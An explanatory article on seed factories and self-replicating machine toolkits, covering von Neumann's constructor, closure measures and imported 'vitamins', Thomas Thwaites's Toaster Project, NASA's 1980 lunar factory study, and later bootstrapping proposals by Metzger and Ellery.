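# Seed factories and minimal machine toolkits for rebuilding industry

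## What a seed factory is and how its independence is measured

A seed factory is a small starting set of machines designed to make more and better machines until it grows into a much larger industrial base. An ordinary factory buys its machine tools from other firms and makes goods for sale, whereas a seed factory uses much of its early output to expand itself. Someone who wants to build an industry in a remote place therefore has to ship only the starting set.

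Much of the early engineering work was aimed at space, because sending freight there is so expensive. In 1980 a NASA summer study proposed landing a 100-ton "seed" on the Moon that would grow using local soil. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, eds., 1982) describes the plan in detail. Robert Freitas had already used the word "seed" for a 433-ton package in a design for an interstellar mission. A later free online textbook, *Seed Factories* (Eder, 2013), treats the idea as a new way to organize production that builds on existing industrial technology.

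### Von Neumann's constructor

The theory of self-copying machines is older than any of these designs. The mathematician John von Neumann discussed such machines in a lecture in Pasadena on 20 September 1948, which he published as *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*. He had to answer two objections. The first was that a machine can only make things simpler than itself, as an assembly line does when it makes cars. The second was that a machine needs a description of itself to make a copy, and because that description is part of the machine, it would have to include a description of itself, and so on without end.

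Von Neumann's answer has four components, labeled here as in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004). A constructor, A, builds whatever machine a blueprint describes. A copier, B, duplicates a blueprint without acting on it. A controller, C, switches the other two on and off. The fourth component is the blueprint, written f(A + B + C), which describes the first three components but not itself. To reproduce the machine, the controller first starts the copier, which makes a second blueprint. It then starts the constructor, which follows the original blueprint to build a new A, B and C and joins the second blueprint to them, completing a second machine.

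The machine avoids the regress by using the blueprint twice, first as data to copy and then as instructions to follow. Living cells do much the same. Ribosomes build proteins from genetic instructions, while a separate enzyme copies the DNA.

If the blueprint also describes another device, D, then each round produces a D along with the copy. This makes the machine useful as a factory, since a machine that could only copy itself would have little value. *From Idea to Reality*, a history of self-reproducing machines in the mid-twentieth century, calls a machine that also makes other things a "maker-replicator" and traces von Neumann's whole design to his wish for machines that do other useful work as well.

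Von Neumann informally described one physical version, the kinematic machine. It moves about in a "sea" of loose spare parts, following instructions on a memory tape. When a part touches its sensors, the machine tests it to identify it. For example, a girder will not carry a signal, and an artificial muscle contracts when stimulated. If the part is the wrong one, the machine throws it back and tries another. According to Freitas and Merkle, eight kinds of part might have been enough. Four handle signals, and the others are a rigid girder, a muscle, a device for welding parts and a device for cutting them apart. The whole machine might have needed hundreds of thousands of these parts, or millions. Von Neumann put off the question of where its energy would come from, and he died in 1957 before finishing the design.

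The sea of parts is a generous assumption. Freitas and Gilbreath give an extreme example, a row of industrial robots in which the first works and the others each lack only a fuse. The first robot takes a fuse from a conveyor belt and plugs it into its neighbour, which then works too. The first has literally reproduced, but its copy was almost complete before it started. Their milestones for a factory that can make anything help correct for this. A system first copies itself from ready-made parts and subassemblies, then from feedstock such as bars and sheets, and finally from raw materials, doing more of the manufacturing itself at each step.

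George Friedman, an engineering professor and research director of the Space Studies Institute, complained of countless assurances that engineers need only implement von Neumann's "blueprint" for a self-copying machine. The Foresight Institute's *Feynman's Path to Nanotech part 3* quotes his complaint. It is fair, because von Neumann showed that such a machine is logically possible but not how to make physical parts such as ball bearings.

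### One machine that copies itself, or many that grow together

A self-expanding system can be arranged in two ways, and the NASA group studied both. In unit replication, one self-contained unit builds a complete duplicate of itself, and the duplicate can do the same. The group's example, taken from *Self-Replicating Systems* (von Tiesenhausen and Darbro, 1980), was a unit with its own mining equipment, parts plant and "universal constructor", which erects the next unit. In unit growth, a population of specialized machines expands as a whole. No furnace, lathe or loader in it can copy itself, but together the machines can make more of each kind. Freitas and Merkle liken unit replication to an organism and unit growth to a factory.

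Existing industry belongs to the second kind and is the best evidence that such a thing can work. Friedman argues, and Freitas and Merkle repeat, that the factories of the United States, taken together, must be able to produce more factories, since nothing else could have produced the existing ones. They also cite Henry Ford's River Rouge complex outside Detroit, begun in 1918, which took in ore, coal and rubber from Ford's own holdings and turned out finished cars. The complex is weaker evidence than it looks, because making nearly every part of a car is different from making every part of another such complex.

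Another advantage of a growing population is that its later machines can differ from its first ones. In J. S. Hall's 1999 plan for molecular-scale factories, described by Freitas and Merkle, each design copies itself for two generations and then builds the first unit of a more complex and faster design. By the fourth stage, the system can discard everything that made up the second. For the Moon, *Bootstrapping Space Industry*, by Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues, proposes starting with equipment that cannot make all of its own parts and improving it there until it can. In their simple model, this requires landing as little as 12 tonnes over about 20 years. A seed factory can therefore do its job without ever replicating in the strict sense of making a complete working copy of itself, but its ability to make machines must keep improving and the outside help it needs must stay affordable.

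### Closure

Engineers describe a seed factory's independence in terms of closure, the share of its own parts, materials, energy and control that it can make or obtain for itself. Matter closure covers materials, parts and the means of working them. Energy closure requires enough power, in the right form, to drive the whole process. Information closure means that the system can direct all the work without outside instructions. A system can have high closure of one kind and low closure of another. For example, a lunar factory controlled remotely from Earth might make all its own parts but still depend on Earth for every decision. A fully closed system still takes in ore and sunlight, but it gathers them itself.

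The NASA study also distinguished qualitative closure, whether the system can make a given kind of part at all, from quantitative closure, whether it can make enough of them. If a workshop's only lathe can cut every kind of gear that a second lathe needs, but wears out halfway through the set, the workshop has qualitative closure for gears but not quantitative closure. The study added a test of speed, throughput closure, which the same workshop would fail if a new lathe took ten years to build and the old one lasted five.

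Gaps in closure are hard to fill because the usual remedy is another machine, which has parts of its own. Suppose the original design has N parts, and making each one requires equipment with x new parts on average. Those new parts require more in turn, so the total is N + Nx + Nx² and so on, which equals N/(1 − x) if x is below 1. At x = 0.5 the parts list doubles, at 0.9 it grows tenfold, and at 1 it never ends. Designers therefore put great weight on using the same few parts everywhere. *Are Self-Replicating Machines Feasible*, a 2015 conference paper, calls standardization essential because a fully closed factory must make all of its components and every tool that makes them. Freitas and Merkle compare the designer's task to writing a sentence that correctly states how many of each letter it contains, where correcting one number changes the letters and upsets the other counts. Freitas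 and Gilbreath called the size of the smallest self-sustaining machine economy unknown.

Most designs stop short of full closure and import the remaining parts. These are called vitamins, because the human body likewise makes most of what it needs but has to get vitamin C from food. Typical vitamins are microchips, ball bearings and precision instruments, which are light and hard to make. Friedman observed that chips head everyone's list because making a few ounces of them takes many tons of equipment. Freitas and Merkle put the ratio of machine to product at roughly 35,000 to 1. Importing can also make sense where full closure is possible. The NASA group calculated that once a lunar factory could get about 90 percent of its material from the soil, getting the last few percent would mean processing ten to a thousand times as much soil. It concluded that importing the final 5 to 10 percent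 might well be cheaper.

### Count, mass and value

A closure figure means little without knowing what its author counted. For example, a hypothetical small milling machine might have 200 parts, weigh 100 kilograms and cost $1,000 to buy in pieces. A workshop equipped with such machines could cast and cut the metal parts but would have to import everything else.

| Part | Source | Number | Mass (kg) | Price |
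|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frame, slides, shafts and gears | Made | 50 | 92 | $400 |
| Screws and nuts | Imported | 140 | 2 | $20 |
| Bearings | Imported | 8 | 1 | $80 |
| Motor | Imported | 1 | 4.5 | $200 |
| Control board | Imported | 1 | 0.5 | $300 |

The workshop's closure is 25 percent by number of parts, 92 percent by mass and 40 percent by value. If it learns to make its own screws and nuts, closure rises to 95 percent by number of parts, but only to 94 percent by mass and 42 percent by value. The workshop is hardly more independent than before, because it still cannot build a working machine without a motor and control board from outside.

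Published figures usually measure independence by mass, which overstates it when the missing parts are light. One lunar factory in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* had a target of 99 percent by weight, and the remaining 1 percent included the control electronics, communication equipment, lubricants and dopants for solar cells (the trace elements that make them work). The range of 90 to 96 percent, common in this literature, needs even more care. According to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, the early studies behind it estimated how much of a space factory's mass could come from lunar sources and did not consider industry making its own equipment, so a factory could fall within that range and still be unable to turn iron and silicon into motors or chips.

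### What imports do to growth

Mass is still the right measure when freight is the main expense. Let c be closure by mass, as a fraction. Each tonne of new machinery contains 1 − c tonnes of imports, so each imported tonne supports 1/(1 − c) tonnes of machinery. This multiplier is 10 at 90 percent closure, 25 at 96 percent and 50 at 98 percent. Friedman used the 96 percent figure for solar cells made on the Moon, which reduces the expensive freight by a factor of 25. Halving the imported share doubles the multiplier, so small gains in closure have large effects when closure is already high.

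Like closure, the multiplier depends on whether it is measured by mass or by cost. For the milling machine in the table, a kilogram of imports supports 12.5 kilograms of machine, but a dollar of imports supports only $1.67 worth. The mass multiplier would have the most effect on the budget on the Moon, while the cost multiplier would matter most in a town with a hardware shop and a parcel service.

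The formula also assumes that imports go only into new machines. Real equipment uses up lubricants, cutting tools and chemicals, and the system has to keep importing any it cannot make, even after it stops growing. A related measure, the Tukey Ratio, allows for this by dividing the mass of outside supplies over a period by the total mass of inputs that self-replication requires. The ratio is zero at full closure.

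Growth depends on imports however large the multiplier is. Suppose the stock of machinery starts at M₀ and doubles every T years, so that after t years it is M₀ × 2^(t/T). Each doubling adds as much machinery as already exists, and a fraction 1 − c of the addition has to come from outside, so imports also double every T years. A 100-tonne seed at 96 percent closure needs 4 tonnes of vitamins for its first doubling, 8 for its second and 2,048 for its tenth. If the supplier can send only 4 tonnes every T years, the factory can add only 100 tonnes in that time. After ten such periods it weighs 1,100 tonnes, compared with 102,400 if it had kept doubling.

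Higher closure reduces the imports a factory needs at each stage, but not the rate at which they grow. To keep doubling with constant shipments, the factory would have to halve its imported share each time, from 4 percent to 2, then to 1, and so on towards zero. This is why Metzger and colleagues plan for closure to increase as the industry grows. On Earth, a small workshop would still depend on outside motor manufacturers, but the limit may be a long way off because the workshop could double many times before its orders became a noticeable share of world production.

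Three questions apply to any machine or workshop proposed as a seed. The first is what it makes, and whether it starts from finished parts, bar stock or ore. The second is what it imports, including consumables, measured by count, mass and price. The third is who does the work, which is easy to miss because of the field's terminology. Freitas and Merkle, for example, call a manufacturing economy self-replicating if it produces all of its own structure, whether people or computers run it. RepRap, a 3D printer that prints some of its own parts, needs a person to assemble the next printer, and that person's hours are an import just as the motors are.

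## Making a toaster from raw materials

In late 2008 Thomas Thwaites, a design student at the Royal College of Art in London, set out to make an electric toaster by himself from raw materials such as ore, using only simple tools. He had nothing like a seed factory, so his attempt gives some idea of how much work a starting set of machines saves.

Thwaites began by taking apart the cheapest toaster he could find, a £3.94 model from the British chain Argos (*The Toaster Project*, 2011). He counted 157 parts, or 404 if he separated everything, down to the 42 copper strands in each wire of the power cord. He estimated that they contained at least 38 materials, including 17 metals and 18 plastics, and that a chemist might find more than 100.

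Thwaites cut the list of materials to five: steel for the frame, copper for the plug and wires, nickel for the heating wire, plastic for the case, and mica to hold the heating wire. Mica is a mineral that withstands heat and does not conduct electricity. Most toasters have heating wire made of nickel and chromium, but extracting chromium creates a toxic by-product, so he chose Constantan, an alloy of about 55 percent copper and 45 percent nickel.

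He also set himself three rules, all of which he ended up breaking. The toaster had to be like one sold in shops, he had to make it from raw materials, and he could use only tools and methods with some pre-industrial equivalent.

### How he obtained the five materials

Thwaites collected iron ore from a former mine, now a tourist attraction, in the Forest of Dean and took a suitcase of it back to London by train. Modern metallurgy textbooks did not explain how to smelt iron without an industrial plant, so he followed a sixteenth-century treatise, *De re metallica*. He built a furnace from a chimney pot, a metal dustbin and a leaf blower. In Clearer Thinking's podcast interview *Becoming a goat to avoid existential dread* (2024), he recalled feeding it for 15 hours. The furnace produced a heavy, magnetic lump that shattered when he hammered it.

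He then found a patent for industrial furnaces that use microwaves. Iron oxide absorbs microwaves well, and at about 1,200°C carbon strips the oxygen from it, leaving iron. Thwaites packed his mother's microwave oven with insulation, added a little of the partly smelted ore and some carbon, and ran the oven at full power for about half an hour. He went through three microwaves, according to Metropolis' *The Cost of Convenience*, but eventually made coin-sized lumps of workable iron. He never managed to make steel, so his toaster had no spring to pop up the toast.

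For copper, he went to a disused mine on the Welsh island of Anglesey. He was not allowed to dig there, but the acidic water in the mine had dissolved copper from the rock. He took some home and used old phone chargers to pass a current through it, which deposited the copper as solid metal. He cast the plug's pins in cuttlefish shells and rolled wire on a machine in his college's jewelry department. Mica was the easiest material, since he could peel it by hand from an old quarry face in the Scottish Highlands.

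He got neither nickel nor plastic from the ground. When he turned to nickel, he had two weeks left before his degree show, and driving to a mine in Finland would have taken five days. Instead, Metropolis reports, he bought 11 commemorative Canadian coins on eBay that were 99.9 percent nickel, and broke Canadian law by using them. For plastic, he asked the oil company BP to fly him to a rig for a jug of crude oil, but BP never called back. He tried making plastic from potato starch, but it cracked, and snails ate some of it. Finally, he melted scrap plastic from a recycling plant and pressed it into a mold carved from a tree trunk. He argued that plastic waste will one day be part of the rock, so he was only mining it early.

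The finished toaster had 23 parts and no timer. It had taken nine months, 1,900 miles of travel and £1,187.54, about 300 times the shop price, not counting his own work. The wires were bare because Kew Gardens had refused to let him tap its rubber trees. He first connected the toaster to a desktop power supply, and according to Make's *Text Tool* (2011) the heating element got hot, but not enough to make toast. Later, at a conference in Rotterdam, he plugged it into the mains. In his talk *How I built a toaster*, he said that it toasted for about five seconds before the element melted, leaving the bread slightly warm.

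### Supply-chain depth

In his 1958 essay "I, Pencil", the economist Leonard Read argued that no single person knows how to make a pencil. According to the summary in Futility Closet's *The Toaster Project* (2025), specialists who never meet supply the cedar, lacquer, graphite, glue and other components, and even the president of the pencil company supplies only a tiny part of the know-how. Thwaites agrees that the same is true of toasters. But Read's claim is only about what one person knows, and the president has no need to learn how to mine graphite because he can buy it. A library or a team of a few hundred people might still be able to hold all the knowledge.

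Andy George, founder of the video series *How to Make Everything*, tried a similar project with a chicken sandwich. He grew vegetables and wheat, milked a cow for cheese and killed a chicken. Today counted 16 steps in all. He could not find an accessible salt mine near him in Minnesota, so he flew to the West Coast and boiled seawater for salt. Inverse's *Andy George Tells Us About His Six-Month, $1,500 Sandwich* reports that the sandwich took six months and cost an estimated $1,500, including travel and production.

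Thwaites spent a similar amount, about $1,837, and took only three months longer, but his product failed. Money and time therefore explain little of why a toaster is harder to make than a sandwich. A more useful measure is supply-chain depth, the number of production stages between the ground and the product, counting the tools used at each stage. The sandwich's supply chain is shallow because living things did most of the difficult manufacturing. The chicken grew the meat, and George could turn wheat into bread in a few simple steps.

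Depth can be defined more exactly. Anything a person can gather by hand has depth 0. Anything else is one stage deeper than the deepest material or tool needed to make it, and if there are several ways to make it, the shallowest counts:

depth(product) = minimum over all methods of [1 + the greatest depth among that method's materials and tools]

Depth is different from breadth, the number of separate materials and parts a product needs. Thwaites reduced the toaster's breadth by cutting its materials to five, but each could still have a long production chain behind it. For example, the heating wire contains nickel. Domus' *Process is Toast* (2012) reported that 30 percent of the world's nickel came from a single mine at Norilsk, in Siberia. The ore there is a sulfide, in which nickel is bound to sulfur, and a typical industrial route from such ore to a heating element has nine stages.

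| Stage | Work | Result | Main equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mine the ore | Broken rock, a few percent nickel at most | Drills, explosives, trucks |
| 2 | Crush and grind it | Fine powder | Steel crushers and mills |
| 3 | Float the metal-bearing grains on bubbles | Concentrate | Tanks, air pumps, chemicals |
| 4 | Smelt the concentrate | Matte, a molten mix of metal sulfides | Brick-lined furnace |
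| 5 | Blow air or oxygen through the matte | Matte with little iron left | Converter, blowers |
| 6 | Refine it | Nearly pure nickel | Chemical tanks, electric cells |
| 7 | Melt the nickel with copper and cast it | Constantan bar | Furnace, crucible, mold |
| 8 | Roll the bar and draw it through dies | Wire | Rolling mill, hard dies |
| 9 | Wind the wire around mica | Heating element | Hands or a winding machine |

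The copper added at stage 7 has its own similar chain. Each stage also depends on specialized knowledge. Jan Cilliers, the professor of mineral processing who advised Thwaites, had spent his career on stage 3, working out the best size for the bubbles.

The chain is longer if it includes the tools. Smelting furnaces are commonly lined with magnesia brick. To make the lining, workers mine magnesite, crush it, burn it to magnesia, press the magnesia into bricks, fire the bricks and fit them into the furnace. These six stages come before the six from smelting the nickel to winding, so this path has 12 stages, compared with nine for the path from the ore. Including the kiln that fires the bricks would make it longer still.

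That kiln has a brick lining too, but the chain ends at cruder kilns that people once built from clay and used to fire better bricks. This is why the definition uses the shallowest method, even if that method is old and inefficient. A seed factory skips most of these stages because it starts with ready-made tools. Every machine in the starting set has depth 0, as does every vitamin, so the factory has to complete only the stages above them.

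Thwaites's coins likewise let him skip the first six stages in the table. He made or gathered three of his five materials from natural sources, a closure of 60 percent by number of materials. But he depended on trains, phone chargers, a microwave oven, a wire-rolling machine and the electricity grid, and could not have made any of them.

### Knowledge, equipment and scale

Thwaites's failures had several causes, some of which would not have stopped a skilled team. He was a beginner working alone, and he told Science Friday in *Searching For Meaning In A Cheap Toaster* (2011) that he was busy with other projects at the same time. His failures therefore don't establish that industry is too complex to rebuild from a small start.

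The iron furnace failed mainly because he lacked knowledge. People smelted iron for thousands of years in furnaces no more advanced than his. He told The Rumpus (2012) that he had used the wrong fuel, coke, because modern furnaces burn it, but in the 2024 podcast he said the fuel was charcoal, so this explanation may be wrong. In both interviews he said that small-scale smelting is more art than science, and that a smelter has to judge the temperature and gas mixture from the color of the flame. He thought he would probably have succeeded after a few more tries, according to a passage quoted in Make's *Smelting iron ore in a microwave* (2009). The missing steel spring was also partly a problem of skill, since European clockmakers were using steel springs by the fifteenth century.

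The main obstacle to making plastic was equipment rather than knowledge. Metropolis reports that the process he considered for making polypropylene, a common plastic, required a catalyst and a pressure of 200 pounds per square inch, while most pressure cookers reach only 15. To use one, he would have had to block the safety valve and heat a flammable liquid inside. He later obtained crude oil from a field in Dorset and distilled it, but found it very hard to separate the hydrocarbons.

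The heating element failed because the wire was not made precisely enough. Thwaites blamed a narrow spot, which is consistent with the physics. The same current flows through the whole wire, so the heat produced per meter is proportional to 1/d², where d is the wire's diameter. The wire's surface area per meter is proportional to d, so the heat per unit of surface is proportional to 1/d³. A spot 10 percent thinner than the rest has to shed 37 percent more heat per square millimeter, and will melt first. Good dies would have made the wire more even. Thwaites also told The Rumpus that he lacked a variac, a device for raising the voltage gradually, which might have let him stop before the wire melted.

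Nickel was hard to get because of distance and time, and a larger operation could have shipped in ore. But the scale of mining required can also be a barrier. Cilliers told Thwaites that nobody could repeat the Bronze or Iron Age in the same way, because miners have used up the rich ores near the surface and now process huge amounts of rock for relatively little metal. This argument is more convincing for copper than for iron, since large mines still dig ore that is more than half iron. People rebuilding an industry on Earth could also use scrap, as Thwaites did with his coins and plastic. Scrap is often far richer than ore, but a factory on the Moon would have no supply of it.

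Skilled workers with a modest workshop would therefore probably do much better than Thwaites, though his project cannot show how much better. It is harder to judge how well a machine that had read every metallurgy text would do. Some of what smelter workers know comes from practice and may never have been written down, but instruments can replace part of that knowledge. The temperature probe Thwaites put in his furnace melted. With a tougher probe and a gas analyzer, he would have had less need to judge conditions by looking at the flame. Practice without equipment is slow. In the podcast, Thwaites described a man who has spent years making things in the woods for the YouTube channel *Primitive Technology*. The man has built a hut, made clay tiles and begun to make metal, but is still a long way from making an electric toaster.

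The amount of work is a separate limit. In a comment on a web page that Thwaites posted in 2010, also titled *The Toaster Project*, he doubted that one person could build a smartphone, or even a toaster, in a lifetime, even with perfect knowledge. This is a guess about one person making everything once. More workers or machines could divide the job, and most of the effort of finding a mine or building a furnace need not be repeated for the next toaster. When Britt, interviewing him for *The Toaster Project*, asked how he would lower the cost, Thwaites suggested making 10,000 at once.

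## NASA's 1980 design for a self-growing factory on the Moon

In the summer of 1980, a team at the University of Santa Clara in California tried to work out how much equipment a factory would need to make a copy of itself from lunar soil. The team met for about ten weeks in a program that NASA ran with the American Society for Engineering Education. Freitas and Gilbreath list the self-growing lunar factory as one of four missions the program considered, along with an Earth-observation system, a space explorer and an automated manufacturing plant in space.

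Robert Freitas designed the version that grows from a 100-ton seed. He and William Zachary explained the choice of size in a 1981 conference paper. One hundred tons was roughly what four Apollo missions could have carried to the Moon, and it fell within the range of earlier estimates for other factories, 15 to 433 tons. A much smaller seed would have needed a different design because some equipment is hard to scale down; the smallest practical acid plant for extracting metals weighed about a ton. The team started the design from the 100-ton mass and from an assumption that the seed would take one year to make its own weight in new machinery.

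### The seed and how it would grow

After landing, robots would put up a small solar array and three radio beacons and level the ground. Five paving robots would then melt the soil with focused sunlight, and it would harden into basalt slabs, forming a round platform 120 meters across. Paving and unpacking would take a year.

In the design, mining robots bring soil to the platform, where three kinds of plant turn it into machines. The chemical plant extracts the elements. The fabrication plant casts parts from aluminum, magnesium, iron and basalt, finishes them with lasers and makes the electronics. The assembly plant puts the parts together. A roof of solar cells 3 or 4 meters above the floor supplies the power, and a central computer, partly buried to protect it from radiation, directs the work. The robots add new machines around the edge, so the factory grows outward as a disk. Two wedge-shaped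 roads, which widen along with the disk, let the mining robots reach the older machines inside.

Freitas and Gilbreath give these estimates for the seed, in metric tons:

| Subsystem | Mass (tonnes) |
|---|---|
| Radio beacons | 1 |
| Paving robots | 12 |
| Mining robots | 4.4 |
| Chemical processing | 15.3–76.4 |
| Fabrication | 0.1–20.4 |
| Assembly, storage, transport and repair | 6.1–7.2 |
| Computer | 2.2 |
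| Solar roof | 22 |
| **Total** | **63.1–145.6** |

The 100-tonne target falls within this range, and the team concluded that it had at least tentatively shown the design to be feasible. But the low total includes only about 0.1 tonnes for fabrication, too little for even the chip-making equipment, which an appendix lists at 7 tonnes.

The power estimates vary even more, from 0.47 to 11.5 megawatts, with 1.7 as the nominal figure. At the 15 percent efficiency the team assumed for another of its designs, a solar roof covering the whole platform would produce about 2.3 megawatts with the Sun overhead, enough for the nominal estimate but not the highest.

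The team's growth table uses working years, each lasting two calendar years, presumably because the factory runs on sunlight and the lunar night lasts two weeks. Setup takes the first working year. If the factory then doubles every working year, it reaches 512 times the seed's size after ten working years in total and can produce 51,200 tonnes a year.

Freitas and Gilbreath also gave a much higher figure, about a million tonnes a year after ten years. They assumed that every existing machine would help build the next unit, so N units could finish it in 1/N of a year. The time to reach N units is then 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/N, which comes to ten working years when N is 12,367. This would still take 20 calendar years, and the machines would have to divide the work perfectly.

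Neither formula accounts for machines wearing out. If a tenth of the factory needed replacing each year, it would grow by 90 percent a year instead of doubling, and would reach about 323 times its original size instead of 512.

### Which elements it needs

The team's most careful calculation was of materials closure, the share of its own raw materials that the factory could get from lunar soil. For each element, they worked out how many kilograms of soil the factory would have to process to make one kilogram of new factory:

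R = O / (E × I)

Here O is the element's share of the factory's mass, I is its share of the soil, and E is the fraction that the chemical plant recovers, which the team set at 0.93. The plant can extract every element from the same batch of soil, so the element with the highest R determines how much soil the whole factory needs.

Iron makes up 13.2 percent of the soil in the Moon's dark plains, so even a factory made entirely of iron would need only about 8 kilograms of soil per kilogram of factory. Hydrogen is far scarcer, at 55 parts per million. If hydrogen made up just 0.2 percent of the material the factory needed, each kilogram of factory would require 39 kilograms of soil.

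The team applied this method to three lists of elements. The first had 84 elements and came from the materials that American industry used in the 1970s. The second had 28 and described the average mix of nonfuel minerals that people consume. The third had 18 and was drawn up by Freitas and his colleagues for the factory itself. Full closure required 2,984 kilograms of soil per kilogram of factory for the first list, 1,631 for the second and only 45 for the third. Closure passed 90 percent by mass at 2 to 14 kilograms of soil per kilogram of factory, depending on the list.

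The team began the short list with materials for structures, furnace linings, magnets and electronics. They added the chemicals needed to produce those materials, then the chemicals needed to produce those chemicals, and so on until the list stopped growing. The final list contained iron, aluminum, magnesium, titanium, manganese, chromium, calcium, silicon, oxygen, carbon, sodium, sulfur, phosphorus, nitrogen, hydrogen, fluorine, chlorine and boron.

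Leaving out the other elements meant finding substitutes. There is no copper on the list, so the factory would make its wires from aluminum and insulate them with spun basalt. Platinum was the traditional catalyst for making sulfuric acid, but iron oxide also works to some extent. The substitutes would help the factory copy itself faster, as well as helping with closure. The team estimated that one copy would take between 100 and 1,000 years with all 84 elements.

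Hydrogen was the tightest constraint. The team planned to process 4,000 tonnes of soil a year, which would yield about 200 kilograms of hydrogen. Water would take 39 percent of it, ammonia 27 percent and sulfuric acid 10 percent. Other chemicals would use most of the rest, leaving 5 percent for leaks and spills. The factory would have to recycle these chemicals almost perfectly, and the team acknowledged that one major leak could endanger the whole system. It suggested remedies such as digging more soil, accepting slower growth and importing a little hydrogen from Earth.

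The design has no permanent imports. According to Freitas and Merkle, the factory was meant to supply all its own materials, parts and energy, including chips, though people on Earth might still control the machines. The team kept the option of importing some parts, known as vitamins, such as chips and bearings, as an alternative that might be cheaper.

Full closure in this calculation applies only to elements, not to parts. To show that the factory could make all its own parts, the team would have had to list every screw and spring, which they expected to take tens of thousands of hours even for a simple system. Instead, the team argued that the factory could make each common type of part, such as bolts, shafts, gaskets and hoses. This is a reasonable first check, but it does not show that the parts would be precise enough or that the factory could make enough of them in a year.

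### The mining robots in detail

The mining robots are a good example of how the team reached its masses. To supply 4,000 tonnes of soil in a working year, they have to deliver 0.127 kilograms per second. The team assumed a round trip of 40 kilometers at 10 kilometers per hour, which takes four hours. It also assumed that the robots would spend half their time on repairs and other jobs, such as grading and towing, so each could make one trip every eight hours, or 28,800 seconds. The load for each cycle is then

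0.127 kg/s × 28,800 s ≈ 3,700 kg

A loader also has to be heavy enough not to tip over when its bucket is full. On Earth, engineers usually make it twice as heavy as its load. Because the team expected sensors to prevent tipping, it used a factor of only 1.2, which gives 4.4 tonnes. It divided this between two 2.2-tonne robots, so that one could keep working if the other broke down. Each would carry about 1.8 tonnes of soil and run on 660 watts from its own solar panels.

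With the usual factor of two, the robots would weigh 7,300 kilograms. But the assumed distance is very pessimistic for a new factory, because a year's supply of soil would come from a pit one meter deep and less than 50 meters on each side, which could be right next to the platform. Shorter trips would allow much lighter robots. The calculation helps show which assumptions matter, but the result could be wrong by a large factor in either direction. Freitas and Zachary themselves called the design's figures "only crude estimates."

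### Starting smaller and importing the chips

Philip Metzger and three colleagues at NASA's Kennedy Space Center later tried to avoid landing so much at once. *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization* (Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues, 2016), which first appeared in 2013, models an industry that begins with 7.7 tonnes of equipment. The first set includes five excavators, two chemical plants, a metal refinery, a machine for making solar cells, eight 3D printers and three humanlike robots for assembly. It produces about 4 kilograms of parts an hour.

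The first set of machines cannot copy itself and instead makes cruder machines from poor alloys. In the model, these machines are 2.5 times as heavy as the originals. Later generations make better materials and more of the electronics.

| Generation | Control | Electronics |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | From Earth | Arrive inside finished machines |
| 2 | From Earth | Imported as complete boxes |
| 2.5 | From Earth | Simple components made on the Moon, boxes still imported |
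| 3 | From Earth, with trials of autonomy | 90 percent made on the Moon, chips imported |
| 4 | Mostly autonomous, closely supervised | 95 percent made on the Moon |
| 5 | Autonomous, loosely supervised | 99 percent made on the Moon, including chips |
| 6 | Almost fully autonomous | All made on the Moon |

The slower version of the plan lands 12 tonnes in all and ends with 156 tonnes of equipment and 60 robots. The faster version lands 41 tonnes and reaches a final mass of 40,000 tonnes, with as many as 100,000 robots, mainly because its printers run at full speed instead of half speed. Because growth compounds over several generations, small changes in the assumptions have large effects. Cutting the time with solar power from 70 percent to 40 percent reduces growth by more than a factor of ten. If the robots take three times as long to assemble each machine, the plan needs either 83 tonnes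 landed or another six to eight years.

Printing speed is the most worrying assumption. The model uses 0.5 kilograms an hour for each printer, but commercial machines at the time managed 0.10 to 0.15. Metzger and colleagues calculated that a 300-kilogram printer working at 0.1 kilograms an hour, 70 percent of the time, could print its own weight in about three months. This seems to be a mistake. At that average rate of 0.07 kilograms an hour, it would take about 4,300 hours, or nearly six months, and a crude copy 2.5 times as heavy would take almost 15 months. To reduce the amount of printing, they sensibly proposed printing molds and casting most parts in them.

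The other difficulty is making chips. To keep chip imports from growing with the industry, the plan needs lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon. The model sets aside 80 tonnes of construction equipment and 10 tonnes of metal for building dust-free laboratories. Metzger and colleagues expected that making lithography machines would eventually be no harder for robots than for people, but people find it very hard and depend on many layers of suppliers for lenses, lasers and pure chemicals. The model doesn't list the equipment for making these.

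The low cost estimate is also incomplete, because the paper leaves out the cost of developing the technology and paying people to control the robots. At $10,000 per kilogram to low Earth orbit, and with four kilograms launched for each one landed, the launches would cost about $0.5 billion to land 12 tonnes of equipment and $4 billion to land 100 tonnes.

### Using fewer materials

Alex Ellery, a space engineer at Carleton University in Canada, has looked for a simpler kind of machine to copy. In *How to Build a Biological Machine Using Engineering Materials and Methods* (2020), Ellery treats the 3D-printed electric motor as the key component. Rovers, pumps, robot arms and 3D printers are all arrangements of motors with controls. A factory that could print motors, control circuits and frames could therefore make most of its own equipment from a short list of parts.

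Ellery's list of materials is also short. In slides for a NASA presentation, he assigned lunar materials to each function: iron and aluminum for structures, glass and ceramics for insulation, nickel and aluminum for wiring, silicone for flexible parts, and tungsten for parts that get very hot.

For electronics, Ellery proposed using vacuum tubes, the glass devices that computers used before transistors. A heated filament gives off electrons, and a voltage on a metal grid controls how many get through, so the tube can work as a switch or an amplifier. In Space.com's *Self-Replicating 3D Printers Could Build Moon Bases, Fight Global Warming*, he said solid-state electronics would be "virtually impossible" to make on the Moon. A tube needs only nickel, tungsten, glass and Kovar, an alloy of iron, nickel and cobalt that seals well to glass.

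Tungsten may be in short supply. According to the soil data in the 1980 study, 4,000 tonnes of soil contain about 680 kilograms of nickel and 160 kilograms of cobalt, but only 1.4 kilograms of tungsten. That could be enough for thousands of tiny filaments, but not for furnace parts. The factory would need a richer source or far more soil.

Size is another problem, because a general-purpose processor contains many switches and each tube is bulky. *Is In Situ Electronics Fabrication Feasible on the Moon?* describes a way around this, in which the factory would print a separate neural network circuit for each task instead of building one processor to run every program. The instructions for printing these circuits would be in magnetic core memory, which stores each bit in a small magnetic ring. But the 1980 team estimated that a full description of its seed would take 272 billion bits, which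 would require as many rings. A tube-based factory would need a much shorter description or have to keep its instructions on Earth.

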